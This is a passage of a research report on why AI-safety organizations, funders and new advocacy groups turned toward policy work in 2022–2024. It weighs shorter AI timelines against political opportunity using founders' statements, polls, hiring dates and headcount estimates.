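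Hendrycks, the center's director, told the New York Times that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had raised such concerns only in private. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that the center kept it to 22 words so that experts who disagreed about particular risks and remedies could all sign. Hendrycks did not want to weaken the message with "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". The center first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely. The statement then reached the AI companies, where employees began to sign.

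The Center for AI Safety released its statement when the public was already worried about AI. Its press release cited a recent poll in which 61% of Americans said that AI threatened humanity's future. The center didn't forecast when dangerous AI would arrive, but this is weak evidence that its staff had no forecast in mind, since including a date would have divided the signers, as a list of policies would have.

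The Future of Life Institute treated another group's campaign as an opportunity. On the day the statement came out, the institute's *FLI on "A Statement on AI Risk" and Next Steps* (2023) described the statement's view as "now mainstream" and called for immediate action modelled on the treaties against nuclear and biological weapons.

### Karnofsky's leave of absence

Karnofsky gave two reasons for leaving grantmaking in his February 2023 announcement. The first was that transformative AI might come soon. The second, unrelated to AI, was that he had always wanted to help build several organizations instead of running one indefinitely. He and his colleagues had been discussing since 2018 how Open Philanthropy could manage without him. He told the staff about his leave on 20 January, before GPT-4, the pause letter or any of that year's summits and statements.

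Karnofsky's reply about timelines and opportunities came on 21 March, a month after the announcement and a week after GPT-4's release. In the same reply, he told a reader who had asked that he was not switching from a marathon to a sprint, which fits badly with a sudden alarm. He did not expect to work longer hours, and since becoming a father he had generally worked less than he did a few years earlier.

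Karnofsky's wife was the president and a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies whose standards he planned to work on. He acknowledged that this conflict of interest might limit him to giving advice or rule out the work altogether. One reader warned that companies could design self-regulation mainly to look helpful and so keep governments away. If they did, Karnofsky's first project could have worked against the kind of policy that other safety groups were starting to seek. After his leave, he stayed at Open Philanthropy as director of AI strategy, working only on AI.

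| Who | When | Reason given | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | January 2024 | Alignment will probably fail, but events "have shifted the Overton window" | Opportunity, and pessimism about alignment |
| Future of Life Institute | March 2023 | AGI could come "sooner than many expected", and a pause could "channel the political will" | Both |
| Center for AI Safety | May 2023 | The statement would "open up discussion" | Opportunity, which the center was trying to enlarge |
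| Karnofsky | February and March 2023 | "partly about AI timelines, partly about the opportunities I see" | Both, and his plans for his own career |

### Reasons written after the decision

Organizations usually announce a change of direction after making it, when they have had time to find good reasons for it. MIRI's January 2024 update explained a shift that had happened during 2023. By the end of 2024 its account had changed, and MIRI told potential donors that alignment research had gone "far too slowly" and that its new focus followed "as a consequence". MIRI no longer gave the Overton window as a reason for the shift, and mentioned greater public attention only later, as something that might make fundraising easier. A donor who read only the second account would conclude that pessimism alone had driven MIRI into policy, which is hard to believe given the previous four years of its history.

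The earlier writings partly answer this doubt, because Soares and Yudkowsky wrote them before the decision and could not have shaped them to fit it. Soares's 2020 admission and Yudkowsky's 2022 essay establish that the pessimism was real and came first. The "tiny flash of hope" in the TIME article shows that Yudkowsky noticed a change in how outsiders reacted about nine months before Bourgon made it part of an official explanation.

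Internal documents would settle more of the question. MIRI's board minutes and budget drafts from January to March 2023 would show whether it approved a communications campaign before or after the podcast interview and the TIME article went well. If it approved the campaign before, pessimism mattered more than the dates above suggest. The Future of Life Institute consulted Bengio, Russell and the heads of several other nonprofits when it wrote the pause letter, and their correspondence would probably show whether anyone expected the labs to comply. For the Center for AI Safety, the most useful document would be its first message to Hinton and the other early signers, since it had no need to leave out dates when writing privately to a worried colleague. Any written record of what Karnofsky told his staff on 20 January 2023 could show whether he gave them the same reasons he gave the public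 a month later, and which he put first.

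## Why new advocacy groups were founded in 2023

MIRI, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety all existed before ChatGPT, but at least five other groups that campaign on extreme risks from AI were founded between the spring and autumn of 2023. Their founders explained their reasons in forum posts, press releases and job advertisements. They wrote most of these within weeks of starting, when the reasons were fresh, but each text was also a pitch for volunteers, money or press coverage.

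### Two campaigns started by newcomers

Nik Samoylov ran a market research company. In *Campaign for AI Safety*, posted on the forum LessWrong by 1 April 2023, he proposed a campaign to teach the public about extinction risk. At that point, the campaign consisted of Samoylov and his wife. He broadly agreed with Yudkowsky, and wanted laws and treaties to contain the risk while researchers looked for a solution.

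Samoylov did not think that people in power were ready to listen. People had laughed at a White House press briefing when a reporter raised Yudkowsky's argument, and he took it as a sign of how far public debate was from sensible caution. But his own opinion of AGI had changed. He told a commenter that he had "lived happily believing AGI was just nonsense" until "a rude shock a couple of weeks ago", probably around the release of GPT-4.

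This is strong evidence for the timeline explanation, but Samoylov had no earlier forecast to shorten. He had only just started to believe that advanced AI would arrive at all, so he could equally be described as having discovered the problem.

Readers mostly urged him to slow down. One warned of the unilateralist's curse. When many people could each act alone, the most optimistic of them tends to do something the others had good reason to avoid. Another reader preferred to leave decisions to AI researchers, since politicians would probably be "clueless". Established people in the field had avoided mass campaigning partly on purpose, so a newcomer who did not share their caution found no one else doing it.

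The Campaign for AI Safety had very little money. In an early newsletter, reposted in *An update on the Campaign for AI Safety dot org*, Samoylov reported receiving $2,073.24 from donors and subscribers, which he said was less than a week of campaigning cost. He was running a test radio advertisement in Cairns, Australia, and using surveys to find out which billboards and arguments worked. Within months the campaign was also responding to official consultations, including one by Britain's competition regulator, as Samoylov reported in *Update from Campaign for AI Safety*.

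Joep Meindertsma, who ran a Dutch software company, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, according to PauseAI's *About Us*. Seven people came to the group's first action, a protest outside Microsoft's offices in Brussels on 23 May. PauseAI began with volunteers working in their free time and became a registered foundation in February 2024.

Meindertsma described his reasons in Clearer Thinking's *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it* (2024). For about seven years he had thought about AI safety as an interesting abstract topic, since "it wasn't going to happen in my lifetime". Around the launch of GPT-4 he came to feel that it could happen "pretty soon", and he cried every few days for about two months.

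The press release for the Brussels protest supports this recollection with evidence from the time. PauseAI (2023) wrote that AI had advanced faster than expected, and gave the example of university entrance exams, which GPT-4 had passed in March 2023 although a 2020 estimate had put that in 2050. PauseAI also argued that governments had to impose a pause because AI companies would not give up their competitive positions voluntarily, and cited a recent American survey in which more than 60% of the public favored one. It asked governments to hold a summit on the risks, and protested outside the one Britain held that November.

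Some weeks after the Brussels protest, Meindertsma wrote an op-ed with Otto Barten, the director of a Dutch nonprofit that informs the public about existential risk. They called these risks "now widely recognized" and noted that the UN Secretary-General and the British prime minister had echoed the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety published that statement a week after the protest, so the leaders' responses can't be why Meindertsma started PauseAI, although the op-ed alone makes the group look like a case of political opportunity.

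Fear that AGI was near also motivated some of the funding for new projects. Greg Colbourn, a donor who felt "quite isolated" and was looking for others to join him, wrote in *Funding circle aimed at slowing down AI* that he had been extremely concerned since GPT-4 and expected AGI within about five years. He no longer thought that more safety research would be enough. He had given over $150,000 to efforts to slow AI down, mostly as seed money for individuals and for projects too new to be organizations. He did not cite receptive governments as a reason for his giving.

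### Washington in August 2023

Daniel Colson, an entrepreneur who had also researched catastrophic risks, launched the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) in August 2023 by publishing a poll. The institute's announcement, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, said that most people working on AI policy were either academics or had an interest in advancing the technology. It argued that there was nobody to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and recommend laws. The announcement named no funder.

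AIPI believed that the public was ready to act on AI but politicians were not. Most voters wanted AI to slow down, which gave politicians a reason to support slowing it, but AI was "currently less salient" than other issues. The institute meant to use polls to "pressure lawmakers to take action", which would have been less necessary if they had already been eager to act.

On 28 August 2023, Thomas Larsen announced the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group with a different view of Congress, in *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* (Larsen, 2023). Larsen led the group, Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer, was in charge of legislation, and Jakub Kraus ran operations. Its first funding came from Lightspeed Grants, a fast grantmaking program, and from private donors, but it was short of money. Its first project was a draft law to create a federal authority that would license advanced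 AI systems, monitor the hardware behind them, and have emergency powers to shut development down.

Larsen's group gave the clearest opportunity motive of the five. It wanted to "harness the current energy" and pass a law in "this policy window", which is Kingdon's term. In the same paragraph it described a gap, since many organizations were developing ideas and building influence to use later. Larsen's group would instead draft legislation, lobby for it immediately, and tell officials openly that its reason was the risk of extinction.

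Seven weeks later, in a memo to the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the American government, Larsen (2023) wrote that the center saw a significant chance of the AI systems it was worried about arriving in "the next 3–10 years". So the group had both motives, but it emphasized political opportunity when recruiting staff and short timelines when warning officials. This makes sense because job applicants on a forum full of worried people did not need to hear that time was short, but might have doubted that Congress would act.

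Outside reporting supports Larsen's view of Congress. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that AI had become one of the hottest topics on Capitol Hill since ChatGPT's release. She also wrote that several well-funded AI think tanks had opened in recent months, most of them linked to effective altruism.

The Center for AI Safety has a separate lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Its founding date is harder to establish, but it would in any case be an expansion of an existing organization. By December 2023, the Center for AI Safety (2023) listed advocacy as one of its three kinds of work, alongside research and field-building. It said that research and regulation both had to happen quickly "due to unknown timelines on AI progress". Uncertainty about timelines is a reason to hurry even without a new forecast, because they could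 turn out to be short.

### ControlAI and the summit

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI in October 2023, a few weeks before the Bletchley summit. He was also working at Conjecture, an alignment research company. It is unclear who first funded ControlAI.

The leading AI companies had by then settled on "responsible scaling policies", under which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* described these policies as a way for companies to keep building more powerful models "without limits or guardrails". The group's first campaign aimed to stop the summit from endorsing them. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) argued that voluntary commitments were an inadequate response to extinction risk. It proposed an international consortium to oversee advanced AI and a worldwide cap on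 the computing power used to train it.

Distrust of AI companies is clearly the main motive here, but the timing suggests that political opportunity also played a part. Nobody would found a group to influence a summit's final text unless governments were about to write one. On this reading, the political opening led to ControlAI's founding because it posed a threat. Officials looking for proposals might adopt the ones the companies had ready. Kingdon's theory easily accounts for this, although the usual version of the opportunity explanation leaves it out.

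ControlAI later listed the summit's failure to endorse scaling policies among its own achievements. Many governments had to agree on the summit's text, so the omission could have many other causes.

### What the early polls measured

AIPI's first poll is the best evidence of how a founder judged public opinion. YouGov surveyed 1,001 American voters online from 18 to 21 July 2023, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. Of these voters, 72% preferred slowing AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up, while 62% were mainly concerned about AI and 21% were mainly excited. Most thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence (76%), and most did not trust technology executives to regulate it (82%). The institute gave two figures for the share who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, 83% at the top of its announcement and 86% further down.

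One poll question took almost all its wording from the extinction statement, and 70% of respondents agreed with it, though that wording is hard to disagree with. The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* reported that 56% supported a federal agency to regulate AI, 14% opposed it, and 30% were unsure.

The result on slowing AI depended heavily on the options offered. AI Impacts collected American polls from 2023 and *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* adds another:

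| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April | Support or oppose a six-month pause on some AI development | 69% support, 13% oppose |
| AIPI, July | Slow AI down or speed it up | 72% slow, 8% speed up |
| Data for Progress | Choose between a message for slowing and one against | 56% for, 35% against |
| AIMS | Whether the pace is too fast, fine or too slow | 49% too fast, 30% fine, 2.5% too slow |
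| Public First | Accelerate, slow, or continue at about the same pace | 33% slow, 39% same pace, 11% accelerate |

Support for slowing AI development was lowest when people could choose to leave things as they were. It was high in April, when YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about a pause after telling them that more than 1,000 technology leaders wanted one and feared "profound risks to society and humanity". In all of these polls, more people wanted slower development than faster, so the founders were right that the public leaned toward slowing down, though they may have overestimated how strongly.

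It is less clear that the public had recently changed its mind. In 2018, the Centre for the Governance of AI asked Americans whether AI needed careful management, and 83% agreed. By 2023 the figure was 91%, according to GovAI's *Increasing consensus AI requires careful management*. The statement is very mild, so these figures don't show how many people feared extinction in either year. Attention to AI grew only modestly in the months after ChatGPT came out. In Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023), the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 33% the following August.

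Part of the political opening may have come from advocates discovering that the public was already worried, rather than from the public becoming more worried. Meindertsma said that people were more concerned than he had expected, and Yudkowsky's friends had been similarly surprised that spring. A founder who asked people in 2021 might have found much the same worry, but few journalists would have wanted to report it.

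AIPI's stated core mission was to demonstrate that the public had valid concerns and wanted regulation, so it had settled on a conclusion before it began polling. In September it published another survey, of 1,118 voters, under the headline *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*. ControlAI also used polling before the summit. The Campaign for AI Safety (2023) told its supporters that a ControlAI poll with YouGov had found that 60% of Britons favored a global ban on AI smarter than humans.

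### Urgency in the streets, opportunity in the offices

The founding texts only roughly fit the pattern one might expect, in which protest groups write mostly about urgency and lobbying or polling groups mostly about receptive officials.

| Group and start | Little time left | Receptive public or officials | Distrust of AI companies | Gap left by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign for AI Safety, by 1 April | Yes, after a sudden change of mind | No, the debate was far from ready | Slight | Public understanding was missing |
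| PauseAI, May | Yes | The public at first, leaders later | Yes | Nobody else was protesting |
| AIPI, August | Only in general terms | The public, but not yet politicians | Yes | Yes, explicitly |
| Center for AI Policy, August | Yes, in an October memo | Yes, a "policy window" | Implied by its licensing plan | Yes, explicitly |
| ControlAI, October | Not a main theme | Two readings | Yes, the main motive | Others were too quiet, as Miotti said later |

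The two public campaigns put urgency first, and both founders traced it to the weeks around GPT-4's release. One of the Campaign for AI Safety's supporters thought there were only "a few months" to get a pause. The office-based groups wrote less about how much time was left, but only the Center for AI Policy clearly said that lawmakers were ready to act. AIPI thought lawmakers needed pushing, and ControlAI feared what they might agree to.

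A more useful distinction is between the public and officials. PauseAI and AIPI both thought the public was far more concerned about AI than governments were, and they tried to close that gap, PauseAI through demonstrations and AIPI through polling. Holly Elmore, who went on to run PauseAI's American branch, made the same argument to early donors. She wrote in *Organizing to pause the development of AI* that demonstrations would show representatives that voters cared and help them resist pressure from industry. Years later, PauseAI still described visible public support as the missing element, and recalled a member of the European Parliament who agreed with the group but could not act without it.

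This political opening was weaker than the one that drew MIRI in, since nobody in government had asked these founders for anything. It was still an opening, though, and it would not have existed if the public had been indifferent. There are only five groups, each with one or two founders, so the pattern could easily reflect the personalities of a few people. It could also come from the work itself, because a protest organizer has to persuade people to give up part of a workday, and telling them that Congress is receptive will not persuade them.

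### Who entered, and who lasted long enough to count

Groups founded in 2023 had no earlier strategy to abandon. The main question is why people already working on AI safety moved into policy, and these groups' founding texts can explain only why newcomers entered it that year. Samoylov had worked in market research and Meindertsma in software. Neither gave up a research program to campaign, so their alarm at GPT-4 can't explain what MIRI or Open Philanthropy did.

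Researchers can study only the groups that lasted long enough to leave a record. Suppose ten frightened people try to start a campaign every year. One finds enough volunteers and donors to continue in a year when few people are interested, and five do in a year when the subject is on the front pages. All six founders would truthfully say they acted because time was short, but the increase from one group to five would be entirely due to public interest. Founders' motives can therefore all support the timeline explanation even when the number of groups supports the political opportunity explanation.

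PauseAI's first months show how this might work. A protest by seven people in Brussels got an article in Politico. Meindertsma said that later protests got almost no coverage because the story was no longer new, and the group put more effort into recruiting. *Go Mobilize*, a study comparing AI protests with earlier ones against genetically modified food, likewise found that small AI protests had received outsized media attention, although few policymakers saw AI as an existential risk. If the seven had protested two years earlier, reporters would probably have ignored them, and PauseAI might not have lasted.

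Two of the founders were not newcomers. Miotti came from an alignment company, and a Center for AI Policy job advertisement describes Larsen as a former technical AI safety researcher, so his move into policy is one of those this report tries to explain. In August he cited a policy window, and in October he gave a timeline of 3 to 10 years, but he did not say whether his timeline had been longer when he was doing research.

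## When policy staff were hired and policy organizations were founded

The dates of hires and foundings are a useful check on the reasons people gave for them, because people have more freedom in choosing which reason to give than in saying when they acted. Open Philanthropy and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the two employers of AI policy staff with the best-documented hiring, had both begun expanding their policy teams before ChatGPT came out, and neither said it was because of shorter AI timelines. Much larger growth followed, but the most complete count of the field is too rough to show when most of that growth happened.

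### Muehlhauser's late hires

In an October 2023 question session held by Cotra and colleagues, a reader asked why Open Philanthropy was hiring for its AI teams then and not earlier. Muehlhauser, who had led its governance grantmaking since about 2019, replied that his team had felt very unclear about its strategy for a few years and its priorities kept changing. He had therefore thought it risky to hire people into jobs that might disappear when priorities changed again. Looking back, he called this a mistake and wished the team had started growing "at least as early as 2021".

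By 2022 there was "an insane amount of stuff to do" and he had time for almost none of it, so he decided to hire despite the risk. He hired Alex Lawsen, Trevor Levin and Julian Hazell through a couple of unadvertised rounds. They were three of the five people on the governance team that October.

ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. The workload that forced Muehlhauser to start hiring that year can hardly have come from officials who became curious about AI in 2023. His other date, 2021, is weaker evidence because he picked it in hindsight, in October 2023, when anyone short of staff would wish they had hired two years earlier.

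Cotra and the Metaculus volunteers shortened their timelines in 2022, but several other developments could also have given a governance grantmaker more to do that year. The FTX Future Fund was paying for new projects, Open Philanthropy's own catastrophic-risk grants had grown several times over since 2019, the AI Act was going through the European Parliament, and in October the United States restricted chip exports. Muehlhauser described the amount of work but didn't say what had caused it. He also didn't say that his strategy had become clear, only that the work could no longer wait until it did.

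In the same session, Jason Schukraft, whose team compared different causes, told applicants that Open Philanthropy had no "house view" on AI timelines, and that his team might occasionally survey senior staff about their views. Muehlhauser could still have acted on his own forecast, but the organization had no agreed date to reorganize around.

### GovAI's policy team

Policy hiring rose a little after forecast AI timelines shortened in spring 2022, as the timeline explanation predicts. Muehlhauser's private hiring rounds were part of the rise. GovAI added to it on 1 August, when *Announcing the GovAI Policy Team* (Anderljung, 2022) introduced a group that would work out what governments and AI labs should do "in the next few years" to prepare for advanced AI.

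Anderljung, who led the team, said it had three members. Jonas Schuett specialized in how companies govern themselves, and Lennart Heim in compute governance, which uses control over computing hardware to regulate AI. They wanted to hire more people, and expected to do some advising and advocacy but leave most of it to other organizations.

GovAI's move into policy seems to fit the timeline explanation in its timing, but GovAI made the plan before forecasts shortened. In its report on 2021, published on 5 January 2022, it said that it would explore expanding its policy development work in the coming year because it had just left Oxford University and now had more freedom in hiring, fundraising and starting programs. The Metaculus forecasts didn't begin to fall until three months later, so shorter timelines can't have been the reason for the plan, though they may have encouraged GovAI to carry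 it out.

The political opening explains GovAI's growth in 2023 much better than it explains the decision to have a policy team. In its annual report for 2023, GovAI called that year "the moment we had spent years preparing for". It wrote memos for British officials, lent staff to the government department responsible for technology, spoke at the Bletchley summit and sent its director to meet policymakers in Washington. It also said that its team had grown rapidly and that more AI governance jobs were available than ever before. GovAI had a reason to emphasize the opportunity, since it planned to hire a full-time fundraiser in 2024 and the report was partly a pitch to donors. Still, GovAI fits Kingdon's picture of an advocate who was already waiting when the policy window opened.

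### The round of September 2023

Open Philanthropy opened its public hiring round on 29 September 2023, during the boom of interest in AI risk. It wasn't mainly a policy round. By 18 October it covered 22 roles:

| Team | Roles |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity and pandemic preparedness | 8 |
| Capacity building (bringing people into the field) | 5 |
| Technical AI safety | 4 |
| AI governance and policy | 3 |
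| Cause prioritization | 2 |

The three governance roles were for a generalist, a specialist in American policy advocacy, and a specialist in technical governance mechanisms, such as ways to check how a company trained a model. The technical team advertised one role and added three more within three weeks, according to Cotra's post about her team. These roles may not all have been filled, since some hiring rounds at Open Philanthropy had ended with nobody hired.

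When another reader asked why the teams were growing so abruptly, Muehlhauser replied that the hiring was "more incremental than it might seem". He and Cotra had already hired privately, and two other team leaders had been hiring for years. They combined their hiring into one round, the most visible hiring event of 2023, because that was less work to administer and many candidates suited several teams.

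By contrast, Open Philanthropy's successor, Coefficient Giving, openly cited timelines when it advertised more than ten roles in spring 2026. It wrote that timelines seemed to be shortening and that there were quite plausibly only a few years left to prepare. It described one of the teams, Short Timelines Special Projects, as working on new projects that other teams weren't covering and that would be especially important if transformative AI came soon.

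In May 2026, Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that his organization had responded to shorter timelines by putting more effort into creating projects itself and finding founders to run them, instead of waiting for applications. His examples included both policy and technical work: a scorecard for AI companies, better monitoring of the reasoning that models write out, technology for verifying agreements, and more outside auditors. Shorter timelines changed how this funder found projects, but the change he described didn't favor policy over research.

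The comparison makes the absence of timelines from the 2023 advertisement only slightly more informative, because by 2026 a funder could say in a job advertisement that transformative AI might be a few years away without sounding strange to most readers.

### McAleese's two counts

Stephen McAleese estimates that the AI safety field grew from 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff in 2022 to 600 technical and 500 non-technical staff in September 2025. His estimate is the closest the field has to a census. He counted full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two half-time workers count as one. He listed every organization he could find, looked at its team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and made an intuitive guess at how many people there worked on AI safety. "Non-technical" is broader than governance because it includes some forecasters and grantmakers.

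The 2022 figure is less certain than it looks. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) gives 86 non-technical FTEs, with a range from 41 to 203, but McAleese said he had put less research into this number than into the technical estimate. A commenter thought about 55 was more accurate, partly because the Center for Security and Emerging Technology wasn't focused on AI safety and few of its researchers should count.

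The table published with the 2025 estimate contains 489 non-technical FTEs at 45 organizations. Comparing the two lists name by name splits that total into three parts:

| Organizations | FTEs in 2022 | FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 that both lists name | 76 | 166 |
| 13 that date from before 2023 but are missing from the 2022 list | Not counted | 128 |
| 20 that date from 2023 or later | None | 195 |

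The middle row includes the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and The Future Society, which all existed in 2022. If the thirteen organizations had been as large then as they were in 2025, the starting figure would have been about 200, and non-technical work would have grown about 2.4-fold instead of fivefold. Most of them were presumably smaller in 2022, so the true growth is somewhere between the two.

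Some of the growth in the first row isn't real either. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence went from 4 to 25, but one of its researchers objected that perhaps only a quarter, or about six, worked on anything relevant. GovAI's rise from 10 to 40 is easier to believe because it matches what GovAI reported about itself.

The third row counts both campaigners and civil servants. It includes 50 FTEs at the European AI Office, 25 at the British institute and 10 at the American one. Governments created these bodies because they had become interested in AI, so the bodies are part of the political opportunity, not a safety organization's response to it. A researcher who left a nonprofit to join one did respond to the opportunity, but the count doesn't separate such researchers from officials who transferred from other departments.

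The same calculation can be done for technical work, where the government bodies are the British institute's research staff and one FTE at ARIA, a British research agency:

| | Technical | Non-technical |
|---|---|---|
| FTEs at active organizations, 2025 | 604 | 489 |
| At organizations dating from 2023 or later | 243 (40%) | 195 (40%) |
| The same, leaving out government bodies | 192 of 553 (35%) | 110 of 404 (27%) |

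New organizations make up no larger a share of the policy side than of the technical side, and a smaller share once government bodies are removed. The founding of groups like PauseAI, ControlAI and the AI Policy Institute was therefore not the main reason the field's balance moved toward policy. Together, those three have 31 FTEs, about 6% of the non-technical total. Growth at older organizations matters more, and so does the fact that the first list left many of them out.

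Only the MIRI entry clearly shows an organization moving from technical work to advocacy. McAleese lists MIRI's technical work, with ten FTEs, as ending in 2024 and a five-person MIRI advocacy group as starting the same year.

### Why the curve bends in 2023

In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese thought growth in the non-technical part of the field sped up around 2023, although a straight line fitted the whole period from 2010 to 2025 well. Neither observation is good evidence of when people were hired, because the model gives each organization its present headcount in every year since its founding. McAleese explained this in the comments when agreeing with a reader, who remembered the field in 2015, that the estimate of about 50 people for that year was too high.

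The model counts all 40 of GovAI's staff from 2018, the founding year McAleese uses, so the people GovAI hired in 2023 don't raise the curve that year. It also overstates the early size of new organizations. It gives Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) 50 technical staff from 2023 onward, but in May 2024 AISI reported that its technical team had just passed 30 researchers.

The curve effectively shows when organizations were founded, weighted by how large each later became. Non-technical organizations founded between 2016 and 2022 contribute an average of 35 FTEs per founding year. Those founded in 2023 contribute 88 and those founded in 2024 contribute 96, which is why the curve bends. Without the three government bodies, the 2023 and 2024 figures fall to 53 and 46, and the largest founding year becomes 2018, with 68.

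The number of new organizations jumped from fewer than three a year between 2016 and 2022 to seven in 2023 and eleven in 2024. Of the fifteen that are not government bodies, ten have five or fewer full-time-equivalent staff.

Even the founding dates are uncertain. GovAI (2026) says it began at Yale in 2016. EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* says GovAI was founded in 2018 as part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and became independent in June 2021. If McAleese had used 2021, that year's contribution would rise from 26 to 66 FTEs, more than in 2023 or 2024 if government bodies are excluded. Changing that one spreadsheet entry would make the boom seem to start before ChatGPT.

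The list also has gaps. RAND, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Institute for Law & AI are among the civil-society reviewers of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), but none is in McAleese's table. The table also omits the Center for AI Policy, Larsen's lobbying group, and Anthropic's governance staff, though it includes OpenAI's and DeepMind's. Adding RAND wouldn't help much with dates, because the model would count a researcher who joined in 2023 as having been there since the 1940s.

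Another of McAleese's figures does not depend on founding dates. About 45 people on Google Scholar listed AI governance as a research interest in 2022, and more than 300 did by 2025. But researchers choose these labels themselves, and the phrase had become fashionable, so many of the 300 may have no particular interest in human extinction or loss of control over AI.

Technical work can also turn toward policy, which a count like this can't detect. Cotra told applicants in October 2023 that she funded some technical research because she expected it to help with policy goals. She thought well over half the value of her team's projects that year would come from showing that models had dangerous capabilities or had become misaligned. Such evidence is useful to companies, but regulators need it too. METR and Apollo Research, which test models for this kind of behavior, both date from 2023, and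 McAleese counts all 50 of their FTEs as technical.

There is no proper count for 2026. In May a commenter on Muehlhauser's post extended the earlier growth rate and got about 1,400 FTEs for the whole field. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that this was probably too low and that McAleese's model was "weird", but had no newer estimate. The extrapolation also treats all the growth since 2022 as real, although part of it comes from a longer list.

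### From a decision to a first day at work

Someone who decides to expand a policy team still has to get a budget approved, write a job description, choose among candidates and wait for the winner to leave another job. Outsiders usually see only the end of this. A few cases have dates for both ends:

| Decision | Visible result | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI plans more policy work, January 2022 | Policy team announced, August 2022 | 7 months |
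| Muehlhauser decides to hire, sometime in 2022 | Hazell starts, August 2023 | 8 to 19 months |
| Cotra starts a private round, around January 2023 | First colleague starts, October 2023 | About 9 months |
| GovAI plans to hire in Washington, early 2024 | Permanent office announced, November 2026 | Over two and a half years |

Paperwork explains only part of the last gap. GovAI originally planned to try one or two researchers in Washington before committing to a team, and it was also separating from the charity that had handled its administration. In its report on 2025, GovAI still listed a larger Washington presence among its plans for 2026. By November 2026 it had five people working on American policy and hoped to have dozens.

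Hazell's start date comes from a staff profile, Coefficient Giving's *Julian Hazell*, and it is a good example of how dates mislead. If a hire takes seven to nine months, one that ChatGPT prompted should start between about July and September 2023. Hazell started in August. Without Muehlhauser's account, anyone would put that down to ChatGPT, and they would be wrong about when the hiring began. (Hazell had previously worked at GovAI, so this wasn't a technical researcher moving into policy either.)

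Grants lengthen the delay because the grantmaker has to hire staff before the grantee can. A grantmaker who starts in August might recommend a first large grant that winter, and the think tank that receives it then needs most of a year to recruit. A decision made in 2022 could therefore lead to a policy analyst starting in late 2024, when observers would naturally credit the Bletchley summit for the hire. Muehlhauser wrote in 2026 that some groups were waiting in his organization's queue because nobody had time to assess them, and that others might have large approved grants that outsiders hadn't heard about. Gates, who used to run an advocacy group, similarly complained in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (2026) that moving money takes time and so does turning it into results.

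Volunteers can act much faster than funders or think tanks. PauseAI held its first protest ten weeks after GPT-4 came out, without a grant or paid staff. If a volunteer, a funder and a think tank had all decided to act on the same day in March 2023, the volunteer would have been protesting by May, the funder's new employee would have started around the end of the year, and the think tank might have had to wait for the funder's money before hiring anyone. The order in which groups appeared in 2023 is therefore poor evidence of who was alarmed first or who was only following the politicians.

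Dates are more useful for ruling causes out than for identifying them. A plan from January 2022 can't be a response to ChatGPT, or to forecasts that fell that April. But a hire in 2024 could be a response to nearly anything that came before it, and for most of the growth in McAleese's count, there is no dated plan to narrow down the possible causes.

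## What career advice and policy fellowships show

An organization can fill policy jobs only if enough people want them and know how to do them. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, has published guides to AI policy work since 2017 and kept several of the old ones online. They record what newcomers heard, at different dates, about why policy mattered. (Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, so this isn't a fully independent voice.)

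### Advice from 2017 to 2023

Miles Brundage, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wrote the first guide, *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy*. In June 2017, Wiblin (2017) described it as recently launched in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*. Brundage considered the work urgent because solutions could take a long time to implement, some questions were easier to settle before people had a stake in the answers, and nobody could rule out a sudden advance in AI. None of these reasons depended on expecting advanced AI soon. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety also gave uncertainty about timing as its reason for hurrying.

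Brundage recommended research over advocacy because there were few good proposals to advocate. He told people heading for government to build career capital, meaning skills, contacts and credentials they could use later, and to take opportunities as they arose, for example if a change in the political climate favored a different agency. Carrick Flynn gave similar advice in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*. Flynn thought much of the work of implementing policies was "on hold" until researchers had a clearer strategy, and that most people should meanwhile try to get into influential positions. Both were describing people similar to Kingdon's advocates, except that they did not yet have solutions to propose.

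In 2019, 80,000 Hours published a longer case for American policy careers, after talking to three senior officials, three other federal employees and three congressional staffers, among others. It also hired Niel Bowerman as its specialist in such careers. By December 2021 its career review, *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*, rated policy and strategy work as equal in importance to technical research and more neglected. It estimated that 20 to 50 people were researching technical safety full time, while a handful worked on strategy or long-term policy. According to the review, research jobs in AI policy were scarce, but policy positions "could absorb hundreds of people". Newcomers would spend their first few years learning how government worked rather than pushing for a particular proposal.

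So a year before ChatGPT, the field's main career adviser already thought that policy needed many more people.

80,000 Hours' advice on AI policy careers changed little after ChatGPT came out. In its 2019 summary, *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy*, it said there was room for hundreds of people to build expertise in roles that "may one day allow them" to work on the most relevant problems. When it revised the article in July 2023, as *Working in US AI policy* (2019), it removed "one day", but it also put "potentially" in front of "room" and changed "a chance" that such a career would achieve little to "a significant chance". These edits give little sign that 80,000 Hours thought a crucial moment had arrived.

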